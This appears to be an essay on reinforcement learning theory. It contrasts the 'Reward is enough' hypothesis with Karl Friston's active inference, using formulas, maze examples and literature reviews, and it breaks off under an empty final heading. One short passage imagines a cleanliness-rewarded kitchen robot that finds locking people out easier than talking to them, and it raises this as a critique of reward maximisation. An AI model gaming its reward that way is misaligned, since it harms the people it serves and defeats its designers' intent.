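# Karl Friston's Active-Inference Objection to "Reward Is Enough"

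## The claim that reward is enough

The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, memory, planning and communication, exist because they bring an animal or a machine more reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all at the AI laboratory DeepMind, published it in *Reward is enough* (2021). The neuroscientist Karl Friston disputes it. He argues that agents act to gather evidence for a model of themselves in their world, and that reward is only one kind of outcome they prefer.

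### Agents, rewards and beliefs

The hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a system can learn from the consequences of its actions. The field divides every problem into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. In a squirrel, for example, the agent is only the part that decides, and the legs and eyes belong to the environment. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation Oₜ and takes an action Aₜ. Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far, and the environment as a function Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ is a source of randomness. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes.

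Reward is a single number that reaches the agent at every step and measures progress towards a goal. The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, and the usual version of that sum counts later rewards for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. An undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, or an average per step, would also fit the 2021 definition. When outcomes are random, the agent maximises its expected return.

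Most agents see only part of the world's state and have to work with a belief, a probability distribution over the states they cannot observe. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the world has moved, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Suppose a squirrel has buried a nut under one of two trees and forgotten which, so each tree has probability 1/2. It digs under the left tree and finds nothing. If digging misses a buried nut one time in five, the probability that the nut is under the left tree falls to (1/2 × 1/5) ÷ (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2) = 1/6. Silver and colleagues define an agent as a mapping from history to action, and whether it computes a belief along the way is a design choice.

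### A hypothesis and a conjecture

"Reward Is Enough" proposes that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent acting in its environment. On this view, intelligence and its abilities are means of maximising reward. The hypothesis leaves open how the agent became good at maximising reward. Natural selection or an engineer could have built it.

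"Reward Is Enough" also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error to increase its reward in a complex environment will in practice develop general intelligence. One can accept the hypothesis and doubt this conjecture, since an agent might need every ability on the list but be unable to learn them from sparse numerical rewards. Sutton made this distinction himself in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Hanson had asked why the paper didn't explain how agents build models of the world. Sutton answered that an agent needs a model to get reward, so a problem stated in terms of reward is enough to drive the agent to build one.

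The claim that reward is enough risks being trivial. Sutton told Hanson that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, that reward is a modern way to formulate a goal, and that a general ability to maximise reward is therefore intelligence "almost by definition". On that reading, nothing could count against the claim. It would also be empty if the designer could choose a new reward for each ability, for example by rewarding every correctly labelled picture to get object recognition. Silver and colleagues recognise this problem and make the stronger claim that a simple reward, aimed at no particular ability, is enough, and that many different rewards would work. This claim could be false, because it depends on what rich environments are like.

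Sutton's older reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal. The reward hypothesis concerns what reward can express, whereas reward-is-enough concerns the abilities that come from pursuing any one reward. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which works out the conditions that goals must meet for the older claim to hold, also keeps them apart. The two claims are independent. Some goals may not fit into one number, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out for goals with incomparable outcomes, but a squirrel that maximises satiation will still need to remember where the nuts are.

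### One reward, many abilities

The argument for the hypothesis is that maximising a reward requires many different abilities. A squirrel trying to minimise its hunger has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, plan where to cache them and remember the places later. Because other animals steal, it also needs the social intelligence to bluff about where the nuts are. To do really well, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection, would have to recognise dirty utensils through clutter and glare, follow conversation closely enough to predict the next mess, and encourage young children to make less mess. The robot needs language because of the demands of the kitchen, even though the reward doesn't specify it.

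"Reward Is Enough" also argues that the choice of reward matters little. In its most extreme example, an agent receives a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. An effective collector would learn to classify pebbles and understand tides, and might persuade people to help, invent new machinery or found a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and colleagues add that their account explains why an ability exists. An animal distinguishes crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten, and a benchmark for crocodile recognition leaves out that purpose.

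This argument is good for ideal maximisers but weaker for real agents. Silver and colleagues write that a behaviour which maximises cleanliness "must" yield all the robot's abilities. That follows only if the robot has no easier way to keep the kitchen clean, and locking people out is easier than talking to them. The examples do show that each ability would help. Whether an agent of limited capacity acquires an ability depends on how much reward it adds and on whether the agent can learn it.

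"Reward Is Enough" then goes through the abilities in turn, treating each in much the same way, by putting a problem that researchers had defined separately back into one agent's stream of experience. The section on knowledge considers how much an agent can know at birth. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. But a human born in the Arctic needs to know about ice and polar bears, while one born in Africa needs to know about savannah and lions, and war or blindness can make two lives differ even more. No agent can hold all the knowledge that might prove useful, so it has to learn the part that its own life requires.

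AI researchers usually treat perception as minimising errors on a set of labelled examples. For an animal, some errors matter more than others. Mistaking a crocodile for a log, for example, has different consequences for a swimmer and a walker. Turning the head to check for a predator also takes energy and time.

Game theorists often define social intelligence through the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead treat the other players as part of one agent's environment. A reward maximiser can then do better than equilibrium play against weak opponents, and it will randomise its moves when opponents could exploit predictable play.

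"Reward Is Enough" takes more of a risk in its claim about language. It acknowledges that models trained to predict text had already done well on many language problems by 2021, but doubts that prediction alone would produce the full range of language abilities. Speech has consequences, as when a salesperson picks words that sell or a listener who understands "danger" avoids harm. The paper also argues that a rich environment may require uses of language that no corpus contains, for instance when people must coordinate against a new disease.

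"Reward Is Enough" treats generalisation as applying what was learned in past states of a single world to its future states. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, sometimes while injured or in a drought, but these situations don't come as separate, labelled tasks. The paper extends this idea to general intelligence by considering a single life so varied that doing well in it requires a vast number of subgoals.

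"Reward Is Enough" has no section on exploration, meaning action taken to learn something. This is a notable omission because Friston's agents value information directly. The paper does touch on the subject in scattered remarks, saying that an agent may hit a nut with a rock to see if it breaks, and that live interaction lets an agent find and correct the most pressing gaps in its knowledge, which a fixed data set would not. In both cases, the information is valuable for the reward it later brings. This view is coherent but leaves a practical problem, because an agent that has not yet found any reward cannot tell from reward alone which experiments will lead to it.

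"Reward Is Enough" includes two sentences on Friston's theory in its discussion of rival theories. Silver and colleagues allow that minimising surprise may produce several abilities of natural intelligence, but they deny that it gives a general-purpose intelligence that one can direct at many goals, such as checkmating an opponent.

### The evidence in 2021

The paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier systems, above all AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose reward was 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that signal, the program learned new opening sequences in Go and when to play safe, and the same algorithm learned a different set of skills in chess. The authors concede that such cases are far narrower than anything an animal faces. Designers also usually give game programs the rules, so the programs skip one of the hardest jobs, learning how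 their environment works. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, did learn its own model, but only of games.

Silver and colleagues also don't guarantee sample efficiency, meaning they set no bound on how much experience an agent needs before it does well. They say that the rate of learning depends on the environment and the algorithm, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Slides for a McGill University course, also titled *Reward is Enough*, call the paper "a thought experiment" and describe most environments in reinforcement-learning research as "definitely NOT rich enough". That seems right. Results in Go support the claim for a small world with fixed rules, and extending it to the natural world is extrapolation.

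### How the authors have restated it

Silver and Sutton (2025) reworded the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. In a footnote, they write that intelligence can "emerge naturally from the maximisation of reward", which makes the conjecture about learning part of the hypothesis. In the main text, they say only that there is an argument that one signal, optimised very effectively, may be sufficient.

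In this essay, they criticize AI that depends on human data. They argue that if an expert rates an agent's answers before anyone has acted on them, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want to use grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the environment, such as exam results, a resting heart rate or measured carbon dioxide. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it rather than guessing from the recipe.

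Silver and Sutton also admit that pursuing one fixed signal does not seem to produce a system that users can steer. They suggest using a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a scalar reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would be used to correct the network. The agent still maximises one number, as in the 2021 paper, but much of the difficulty now lies in the network that computes it.

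Sutton went further in 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked what a general agent's reward function would be, he said that it is arbitrary. It could be winning for a chess player, or perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. He added that there should be a component for "your increasing understanding of your environment". This is consistent with the 2021 paper if the extra reward is a means to another goal, because the paper allows an agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal it serves. If understanding is an end in itself, Sutton has moved some way towards Friston. He also told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, with reward as a small but crucial part. So "enough" did not mean that an agent learns only from reward.

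In July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton had left John Carmack's company, Keen. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed explain the thinking behind the new venture, Oak Lab, in Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They now emphasise learning that never stops. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so every agent must rely on approximations and keep revising them for the part of the world it is in. This is the 2021 argument about the Arctic and Africa, which is now central to their thinking.

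### Why current models do not settle it

It is hard to test this claim with frontier language models, because developers first train them to predict an enormous body of human text and only then adjust them by reward. The reward may come from human preferences or from checking whether a program runs or an answer is correct. A model can already write and explain before this stage, so if it later solves a hard problem, the result alone cannot show whether reward or prediction was responsible. Silver and Sutton note that strong priors from human data reduced these systems' reliance on exploration, which is where a reward maximiser starting from nothing would struggle most. Even AlphaProof, their main example of learning from experience, began with around a hundred thousand human proofs before it generated a hundred million more.

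A failure would be no easier to interpret, because the hypothesis concerns an agent in a long stream of experience, and Sutton's persistent complaint is that a language model's weights never change while it is in use. He told Patel that these models are "not a good way to do science", because nobody really knows what information went into them. Anyone who dismisses their failures as evidence against reward for these reasons must also dismiss their successes as evidence for it. Patel suggested that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed because predicting text does not change the world, though he accepted that a system set to find a mathematical proof does in some way have a goal.

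Sutton told Sequoia that the fluency of language models was "totally unanticipated", and most of it came from prediction. This does not refute the account of language in "Reward Is Enough" (2021), because reward can be enough even if there are other routes to the same ability. But it makes reward look less necessary for explaining language. Sutton now estimates that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

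A cleaner test would start without human data, and Go provides a small example. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, report that AlphaGo's rating rose from about 3,700 points to over 5,000 when DeepMind dropped human games from its training, although the network's design changed too. Silver has left DeepMind to try the same approach on a far larger scale at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia is an investor, summarise the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation", with an agent that learns in "a world built to teach it". But if people design the world to teach the agent, their knowledge enters through the design, and a sceptic could credit that design rather than the reward. Sutton and Javed have a related worry that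 people must notice and fix every mismatch between an engineered simulator and reality, and that any simulation is tiny compared with the world it represents.

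## Friston's case that agents minimise expected free energy

Friston does not appear to have answered "Reward Is Enough" by name, so his objection has to be inferred from what he has said about reinforcement learning in general. The fullest version is in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the AI company VERSES. One section is titled "Model evidence is all you need", a claim as sweeping as "reward is enough".

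*1st Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Friston, Douglass and colleagues, 2021) is the transcript of a conversation from June 2021 in which Friston made a similar case. He said that a machine that learns to act has to go "beyond state action value functions", which score each action in each state, and use a calculus of beliefs that is "all about the reduction of uncertainty". He expected researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps explicit beliefs about how its world works, to reply that they already do this. He answered that they do it by adding heuristics to a value function, when a single objective would cover everything. He also said that his theory is meant to connect established theories rather than replace them, and that many of them are special cases of it.

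Friston has also appeared several times on the AI podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. *#033 Prof. Karl Friston* has a segment labelled "belief-free vs belief-based; beliefs are crucial". The episode probably came out before "Reward Is Enough", since *#67 Prof. KARL FRISTON 2.0* (March 2022) has a chapter on what had changed in the theory "in the last year". In their notes to no. 33, the hosts write that Friston differs from reinforcement learning by "moving away from goal-directed optimisation". This is misleading, because he told the 2021 symposium that active inference commits an agent to optimising a particular quantity, expected free energy. The later episodes have less to do with reward. In the notes to *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (2024), agency is described as a consequence of minimising surprise, particularly in organisms that plan ahead, and *Karl Friston* (2025) is about why intelligence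 can't get too large.

### From persistence to a model

Friston's argument starts from what a thing needs to keep existing. Anything distinct from its surroundings has a boundary, which he calls a Markov blanket, and the inside and outside affect each other only through it. In the No Way Out podcast interview *Karl Friston Decodes the Real OODA Loop*, he divides this boundary into sensory states, which the inside cannot directly change, and active states, which the outside cannot directly change. A person's active states are muscles and glands, because a person can change the world only by moving or secreting.

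A living thing also stays within a small range of the conditions it could be in. A squirrel's body temperature hardly varies, so some sensations are probable for it and others, such as those of freezing, are very improbable. According to the free-energy principle, anything that persists can be described as minimising a bound on the improbability of its sensory states. Friston and colleagues reason that a thing's boundary can last in a changing world only to the extent that the thing predicts and controls what happens there. It must therefore have, at least implicitly, a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and its own actions produce what it senses. They describe continuing to exist as gathering evidence for that model, which they call "self-evidencing".

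The free-energy principle covers much more than intelligence. The white paper applies it to rocks, arguing that the inside of a rock "knows" that its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. In the interview, Friston distinguishes rocks, which only receive influences, from things that also act, and both from things that model the consequences of their actions. He would group a single cell with a very smart thermostat, because the cell behaves functionally but doesn't plan. Only planners need expected free energy. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Friston's work, acknowledges that the account of planning takes "an additional move" beyond the free-energy principle. So one could accept all of Friston's claims about boundaries and persistence and still think that planners maximise reward.

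### Complexity minus accuracy

Before planning, an agent has to make sense of what it has just observed. Let b(s) be its belief about the hidden state s, P(s) the belief it held beforehand, and o the observation. The variational free energy is

F = Σₛ b(s) ln [b(s) / P(s)] − Σₛ b(s) ln P(o | s)

The first sum, complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its earlier belief. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new belief explains the observation. F is never smaller than the surprise, −ln P(o), and equals it when the agent has updated its belief exactly by Bayes' rule.

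The squirrel dug under the left tree and found nothing. If it sticks to even odds, its complexity is 0 and its accuracy is ½ ln(1/5) = −0.805, so F is 0.805 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). If it lowers the probability of the left tree to 1/6, as Bayes' rule requires, complexity rises to 0.243 but accuracy improves to −0.268, and F falls to 0.511. This is the lowest value it can reach by changing its beliefs, and it equals −ln 0.6, the surprise of an observation to which the squirrel had given a probability of 0.6.

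An agent can also get more evidence for its model by acting, because action changes the next observation. A thermostat compares the temperature it senses with its set point and switches on the heater to close the gap. Friston thinks muscles work in much the same way, with reflexes producing the predicted sensation. On this account, the agent adjusts its beliefs in perception, its model's parameters in learning and the world in action, all to get more evidence for the model. In the words of the white paper, model evidence is "the only thing that needs to be optimized".

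The model must encode the agent's preferences as prior beliefs, a condition the white paper puts in brackets. Otherwise, a squirrel that expected to starve could gather strong evidence for its model by starving. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) are more open about this in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, where they say that agents maximise the evidence for a generative model "biased" towards the outcomes they prefer. Without this bias, the theory predicts very little about what an agent will do.

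### How an agent scores a plan

An agent can't calculate F for a plan, because F depends on an observation that it hasn't made yet. It has to average over the outcomes it predicts instead. Let Q(o) be the probability of each outcome under a policy π, and let C(o) be the prior preferences, a probability distribution that says which outcomes the agent expects and seeks. The expected free energy of the policy is

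G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain

The first term is low when the policy promises preferred outcomes. Information gain is the average distance between the agent's belief before an observation and its belief afterwards. It also equals the entropy of the predicted outcomes, H(o), minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state, E[H(o | s)]. Entropy here means unpredictability, measured in nats. Substituting gives three terms:

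G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − H(o) + E[H(o | s)]

Friston explains in the interview that one can group these in two ways. The last two together are minus the information gain, which returns the formula above. The first two together are the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, Σₒ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / C(o)], which he calls risk. That leaves the third term, which he calls ambiguity. So, as long as the agent updates its beliefs exactly,

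G(π) = risk + ambiguity

A plan is risky if it will probably lead to outcomes unlike those the agent prefers. It is ambiguous if the agent wouldn't know what it was going to observe even if it knew the true state of the world. The white paper's example of resolving ambiguity is switching on the lights in a dark room. If observations reveal the state perfectly, there is no ambiguity and the agent only has to minimise risk. This method is called KL control, and Friston told the 2021 symposium that it is what "grown-up engineers" use.

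An agent may also be unsure of the rules of its world, for example how often digging misses a buried nut. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) therefore includes a novelty term, which lowers the score of policies from which the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters. The most probable policy is the one with the lowest total score.

Friston uses the same idea to define an agent. In VERSES's *Karl's Corner* (2025), he says that an agent selects the path that will provide the most evidence for itself as a model, and that language models don't do this because they don't choose what to observe. He adds that a language model would have to issue the prompts to be an agent. His description is fair for a chatbot waiting for a question, but it fits a model running as a coding agent less well, because that model chooses which files to open and which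 tests to run.

### Food or a cue

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a maze. An agent has one step, in which it can try either arm or look at a cue that reveals the correct side. The correct arm yields food with probability 0.9 and the wrong arm with probability 0.1. The agent's log preferences are +2 for food, −2 for no food and 0 for seeing the cue.

Either arm gives food half the time, since ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. The expected log preference is therefore 0, the same as for the cue, so an agent that maximises reward over one step has no reason to prefer an arm to the cue or the cue to an arm. But the agent gains more information from the cue. It learns for certain which of two equally likely sides is correct, a gain of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. It gains only 0.368 nats from trying an arm, because food sometimes fails to appear in the correct one.

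| Choice | Expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 0 | 0.368 | −0.368 |
| Cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Expected free energy is 0.325 lower for the cue than for the arm. The other formula gives the same difference. It requires converting the log preferences into probabilities that sum to one, which are 0.776 for food, 0.014 for no food and 0.105 for each of the two things the cue might show. Risk is then 1.561 for both the arm and the cue. The arm has an ambiguity of 0.325 and the cue has none, so ambiguity accounts for the whole difference.

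The example also helps explain the podcast's distinction between belief-free and belief-based schemes. An agent learns from the cue only if it is unsure whether the food is on the left or the right. If looking at the cue earned a fixed reward in each state, equal to what an agent certain of that state would learn, both rewards would be 0, and so would their average. But looking is still valuable to an unsure agent, because the value of looking depends on what the agent believes.

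A reward theorist can reasonably reply that one step is too short. Suppose the agent has two steps, the food stays on the same side and is available each time, and the agent adds up the log preferences as if they were rewards. If it looks at the cue first, it then picks the correct arm and expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If it tries an arm first, it expects 0 from that step. Either outcome leaves it 90 per cent sure of the side, so its next choice finds food with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and is worth 1.28. The agent therefore looks at the cue first without any term for curiosity, as the account of information in "Reward Is Enough" would predict.

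I think this reply succeeds against any claim that reward maximisers have no reason to explore.

But the two agents value the cue for different reasons, as small changes to the task show. If the log preferences double to +4 and −4, the planner's advantage from the cue doubles from 0.32 to 0.64, while the difference in information stays at 0.325. If the food moves to a random side after every step, the planner no longer has a reason to look at the cue, but an agent that minimises expected free energy one step at a time still looks. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) works out formally when the two approaches coincide.

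Looking at a useless cue is a fault in this maze, but it may be a good habit in a larger world. An agent that is always inclined to reduce uncertainty has a reason to act even before it has found any food.

### Reward as one preferred outcome

The white paper challenges reinforcement learning most directly on what an agent prefers. Friston and colleagues object to selecting actions that maximise "some arbitrary state-dependent reward". Their agent instead labels every outcome by how likely it is that "this would happen to me". Some of these preferences are precise, such as not being eaten or embarrassed. Others are loose, such as preferring coffee in the morning but being happy with tea.

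Friston and colleagues treat Bayesian reinforcement learning as the special case in which the agent has a very precise preference about one outcome, called reward, and is nearly indifferent to all others. A squirrel like this would care about being warm or safe only as far as it affected its reward signal. The information term stays in the formula, so the agent is still curious as well as keen on reward. This is why they compare their theory with Bayesian reinforcement learning rather than with an agent that repeats whatever was rewarded before.

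The translation also works in the other direction. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can define the preferences from a reward function R by setting C(o) ∝ e^R(o). Then ln C(o) equals R(o) plus a constant, so a reward theorist can turn any set of preferences, over coffee, warmth and predators together, into one reward function by taking logarithms. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) goes further and treats minimising surprise as an internal reward, so that Friston's theory becomes a kind of reward maximisation. Having many preferences therefore does not by itself distinguish Friston's agent from a reward maximiser, because his agent also adds them up into a single score.

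The stronger part of the challenge is the claim that reward is "arbitrary". An animal's preferences come from the kind of animal it is, whereas Sutton accepts that a reward could be anything. In the interview, however, Friston extends this idea to a portfolio manager whose prior preferences include a good rate of return and no heavy losses, because that is "the kind of thing I am". Persisting as a physical object does not make a person expect good returns. And engineers who build an artificial agent have to write C(o) themselves, just as they would a reward. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the more modest case that reinforcement learning could borrow the idea of preferences over observations.

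### The dark room

The best-known objection to Friston's theory is that if living things minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. This seems to show that an agent needs something like reward to make it leave.

Friston answers partly by distinguishing two kinds of surprise. He told No Way Out's hosts that it is a "myth" that agents always minimise surprise. In perception, an agent minimises sensory surprise by finding the belief that best explains what it senses. When choosing what to do, it maximises information gain, which he calls Bayesian surprise. The white paper gives the example of someone locked in a large dark room. An unexplored room is full of uncertainty for a curious creature, so the person feels around to find out what is there, and touches a tail, some legs and eventually a trunk.

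That doesn't help once the creature has explored the room and found it empty, so the rest of the answer has to come from its preferences. Surprise is relative to a model, and in a squirrel's model, squirrels eat. Sitting hungry in the dark is therefore very improbable under that model, even if the darkness never changes.

Suppose the maze also has a dark corner where the agent knows that nothing will happen, and the corner has a log preference of 0. Its expected free energy is 0, which is higher, and therefore worse, than −0.368 for an arm and −0.693 for the cue, so curiosity is enough to keep the agent out. Once the agent has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn about where the food is. The correct arm now scores −1.6, entirely because the agent prefers food, while the corner still scores 0. An agent that liked darkness enough would stay in the corner, which would be the right prediction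 for some animals.

This answers the objection, but it requires preferences to be an unusual kind of belief. An ordinary belief that one will eat today should weaken after a week without food. If a squirrel's preference for food weakened in the same way, the squirrel would come to expect hunger and the dark room would stop being surprising. The preference has to persist despite the evidence, which makes it look a lot like a desire. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) accepts this and argues that an agent that minimises expected free energy can believe it is in one state while desiring to be in another. The formula already represents the two separately. In the maze, for example, the agent predicts food from an arm with probability 0.5, while its preferences assign food 0.776.

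Friston's remarks about infants in the interview fit this reading. He says a newborn has no concept of its mother or of kindergarten, so its innate preferences can only be about sensations. Silver and colleagues similarly treat an animal's reward as a signal that evolution supplied and the animal does not choose. Friston's account also leaves the theorist free to pick whatever preferences fit an animal's behaviour, so critics could call it unfalsifiable.

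## Whether active inference differs from maximising reward

Friston co-wrote *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, which proves that, under certain conditions, an agent minimising expected free energy also maximises reward. Any real difference between the two views must therefore lie outside those conditions.

### Where the two objectives agree

The proof turns the reward R(s) in each state into preferences by taking exponentials, as before, but first multiplies it by a number β:

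C(s) ∝ e^(βR(s))

The number β is called an inverse temperature. The larger it is, the more sharply the agent prefers the best states to merely good ones. If the agent can see the state of the world, there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of a policy is

G(π) = −β × expected return − H(s) + constant

where H(s) is the entropy of the states the agent predicts. As β grows, or equivalently as the temperature falls to zero, the return swamps the entropy. Suppose a squirrel can take a sure route to a tree with 1 unit of food, or a random route that ends at one of four trees with 0.9 units each. The random route offers less food but has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386. The squirrel takes it as long as 0.1β is below 1.386, that is, for any β below about 13.9. Above that value, it takes the sure route, as a reward maximiser would. Entropy then only breaks ties, in favour of policies that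 keep more options open.

The theorem requires a finite number of steps and an agent that already knows the reward and how its actions change the world. If the agent can't see the state, it must also compute its belief about the state exactly.

The result also depends on how the agent plans. The standard active inference scheme scores fixed sequences of actions and guarantees the most rewarding choice only when the agent plans one step ahead. A newer scheme, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step to determine what the agent would do in each situation it might meet. In the limit, this is backward induction, which maximises reward over any finite number of steps. In practice, sophisticated inference usually approximates the agent's beliefs, so it maximises reward only approximately.

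The theorem supports Friston's claim that reward maximisation is a special case of his theory. But in this special case curiosity only breaks ties, so we can conclude little from the theorem about the agents he cares about, whose β is finite.

### Rewriting each theory as the other

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) make the broader claim that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active-inference agent with "some implicit prediction and preference models". Their main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that what happens in the environment fully determines what the agent senses and does. They think this is true of people, because large bodies obey classical mechanics.

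The word "implicit" matters here because Da Costa and colleagues interpret the probability of each path that events could follow, given the past, as the agent's preference for that path. On this definition, an agent that nearly always loses at chess has a strong preference for losing. The rewriting may be valid, but it derives the preferences from the agent's behaviour, so they can't explain that behaviour.

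One can also go in the other direction and count information gain as a reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, does this by giving the agent a reward that depends on its belief b as well as its action a:

reward(b, a) = E[ln C(o)] + information gain(b, a)

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, prove that for some problems the match is exact. They consider a planner that solves

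V(b) = maxₐ { R(b, a) + w × I(b, a) + E[V(b′)] }

Here V(b) is the best total the agent can expect from belief b, I is information gain, and b′ is the agent's belief after the next observation. With w = 1, this planner makes the same choices as one that minimises expected free energy recursively. The proof covers problems in which gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged, as with a medical scan, but not a biopsy, which removes some of the tissue it tests.

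Whether this answers Friston depends on what may count as a reward. No fixed reward for each state can replace information gain, as the maze example showed. But if a designer may reward an agent for changes in its own beliefs, then active inference is a kind of reward maximisation, and Friston's objection becomes only advice about which reward to use.

But counting information gain as a reward conflicts with Silver and Sutton's preference for rewards that come from the environment, because information gain comes from the agent's own model. A reward theorist who adds a separate reward for exploring also concedes that the simple reward of "Reward Is Enough" is insufficient, at least for an agent with limited foresight.

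Wei shows that the standard scheme plans as if the agent will never update its belief again. In the maze with the cue, such a planner, if it counted only food, would rate "cue, then left" no higher than "left, then left", because its plans don't allow for seeing the cue and then going to the side it shows. An ideal reward maximiser's plans do. Valuing information gain makes up part of the difference, so on Wei's account curiosity is a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation.

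I find this account convincing, but the theorem behind it is weaker than it sounds. It puts an upper limit on how much return each planner loses compared with the ideal. The limit is lower with the information term, but the actual loss may not be. Wei also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, while a question with two possible answers yields at most 0.693 nats on average. An agent using sophisticated inference already foresees what it will learn, so information gain is an extra, and Wei warns that it may distract the agent from its task.

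### Where the information term comes from

Friston objects to adding curiosity by heuristics. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, doubt that his own objective follows from the free-energy principle. They compare it with what they consider the natural way to extend variational free energy to observations that haven't happened yet:

free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

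expected free energy = E[ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Q(s | o) is the agent's belief after the observation, Q(s) is its belief before the observation, and P̃ is its generative model, biased towards preferred outcomes. The formulas differ only in which belief appears in the first term, and the difference between them is exactly the information gain.

Millidge and colleagues show that the free energy of the future discourages exploration because of its complexity term. Keeping complexity small makes sense for an observation the agent has already made, since the agent shouldn't change its mind more than the evidence requires. But the average complexity of future observations is the information gain, so an agent that keeps it small will avoid learning. In the maze, the cue would carry a penalty of 0.693 and an arm only 0.368. Curiosity therefore comes from choosing Q(s) over Q(s | o), which minimising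 free energy in general doesn't require. Millidge and colleagues propose a different objective, the divergence between the futures an agent predicts and those it desires, which keeps the information term.

In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues ask whether one definition can yield all four of the usual formulas for expected free energy. Defining it as risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, but the researchers find no rigorous justification for that definition. If risk instead compares predicted and preferred hidden states, the definition can be justified but yields only two of the formulas, not including the one with information gain.

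Getting all four formulas also restricts an agent's preferences over outcomes, which must match the outcome probabilities that some mixture of states produces under its own model. Even the correct arm of the maze yields food only nine times in ten, so no mixture of states gives food a probability above 0.9. An agent whose preferences gave food a probability of 0.99 would violate this restriction.

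Defenders respond by deriving the objective from physics. For a precise agent, Da Costa and colleagues equate the expected free energy of a course of action with minus the logarithm of its probability, so the agent is most likely to take the course with the lowest expected free energy. But their derivation is exact only for the formula that adds risk over states to ambiguity. The formula with information gain appears as a lower bound, which fits what Champion and colleagues found. Champion and colleagues also note that this kind of unification concerns systems without random fluctuations, and Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy the assumption of a precise agent. Wei, who works at VERSES, writes that the most widely accepted justification for expected free energy is still that it is intuitive and resembles variational free energy.

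Even a perfect derivation would not determine how curious an agent should be. Cooper and Velasquez say that the theory fixes the weight w at 1 because preferences and information are both measured in nats. But rewards have no natural unit. Wei points out that with preferences proportional to e^(βR), the agent in effect maximises R plus 1/β times the information gain. Choosing β is therefore the same as choosing the weight. Cooper and Velasquez put rewards such as +10 and −100 directly into their formula. If they multiplied every reward by ten, information would count for a tenth as much relative to reward.

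### How the agents perform

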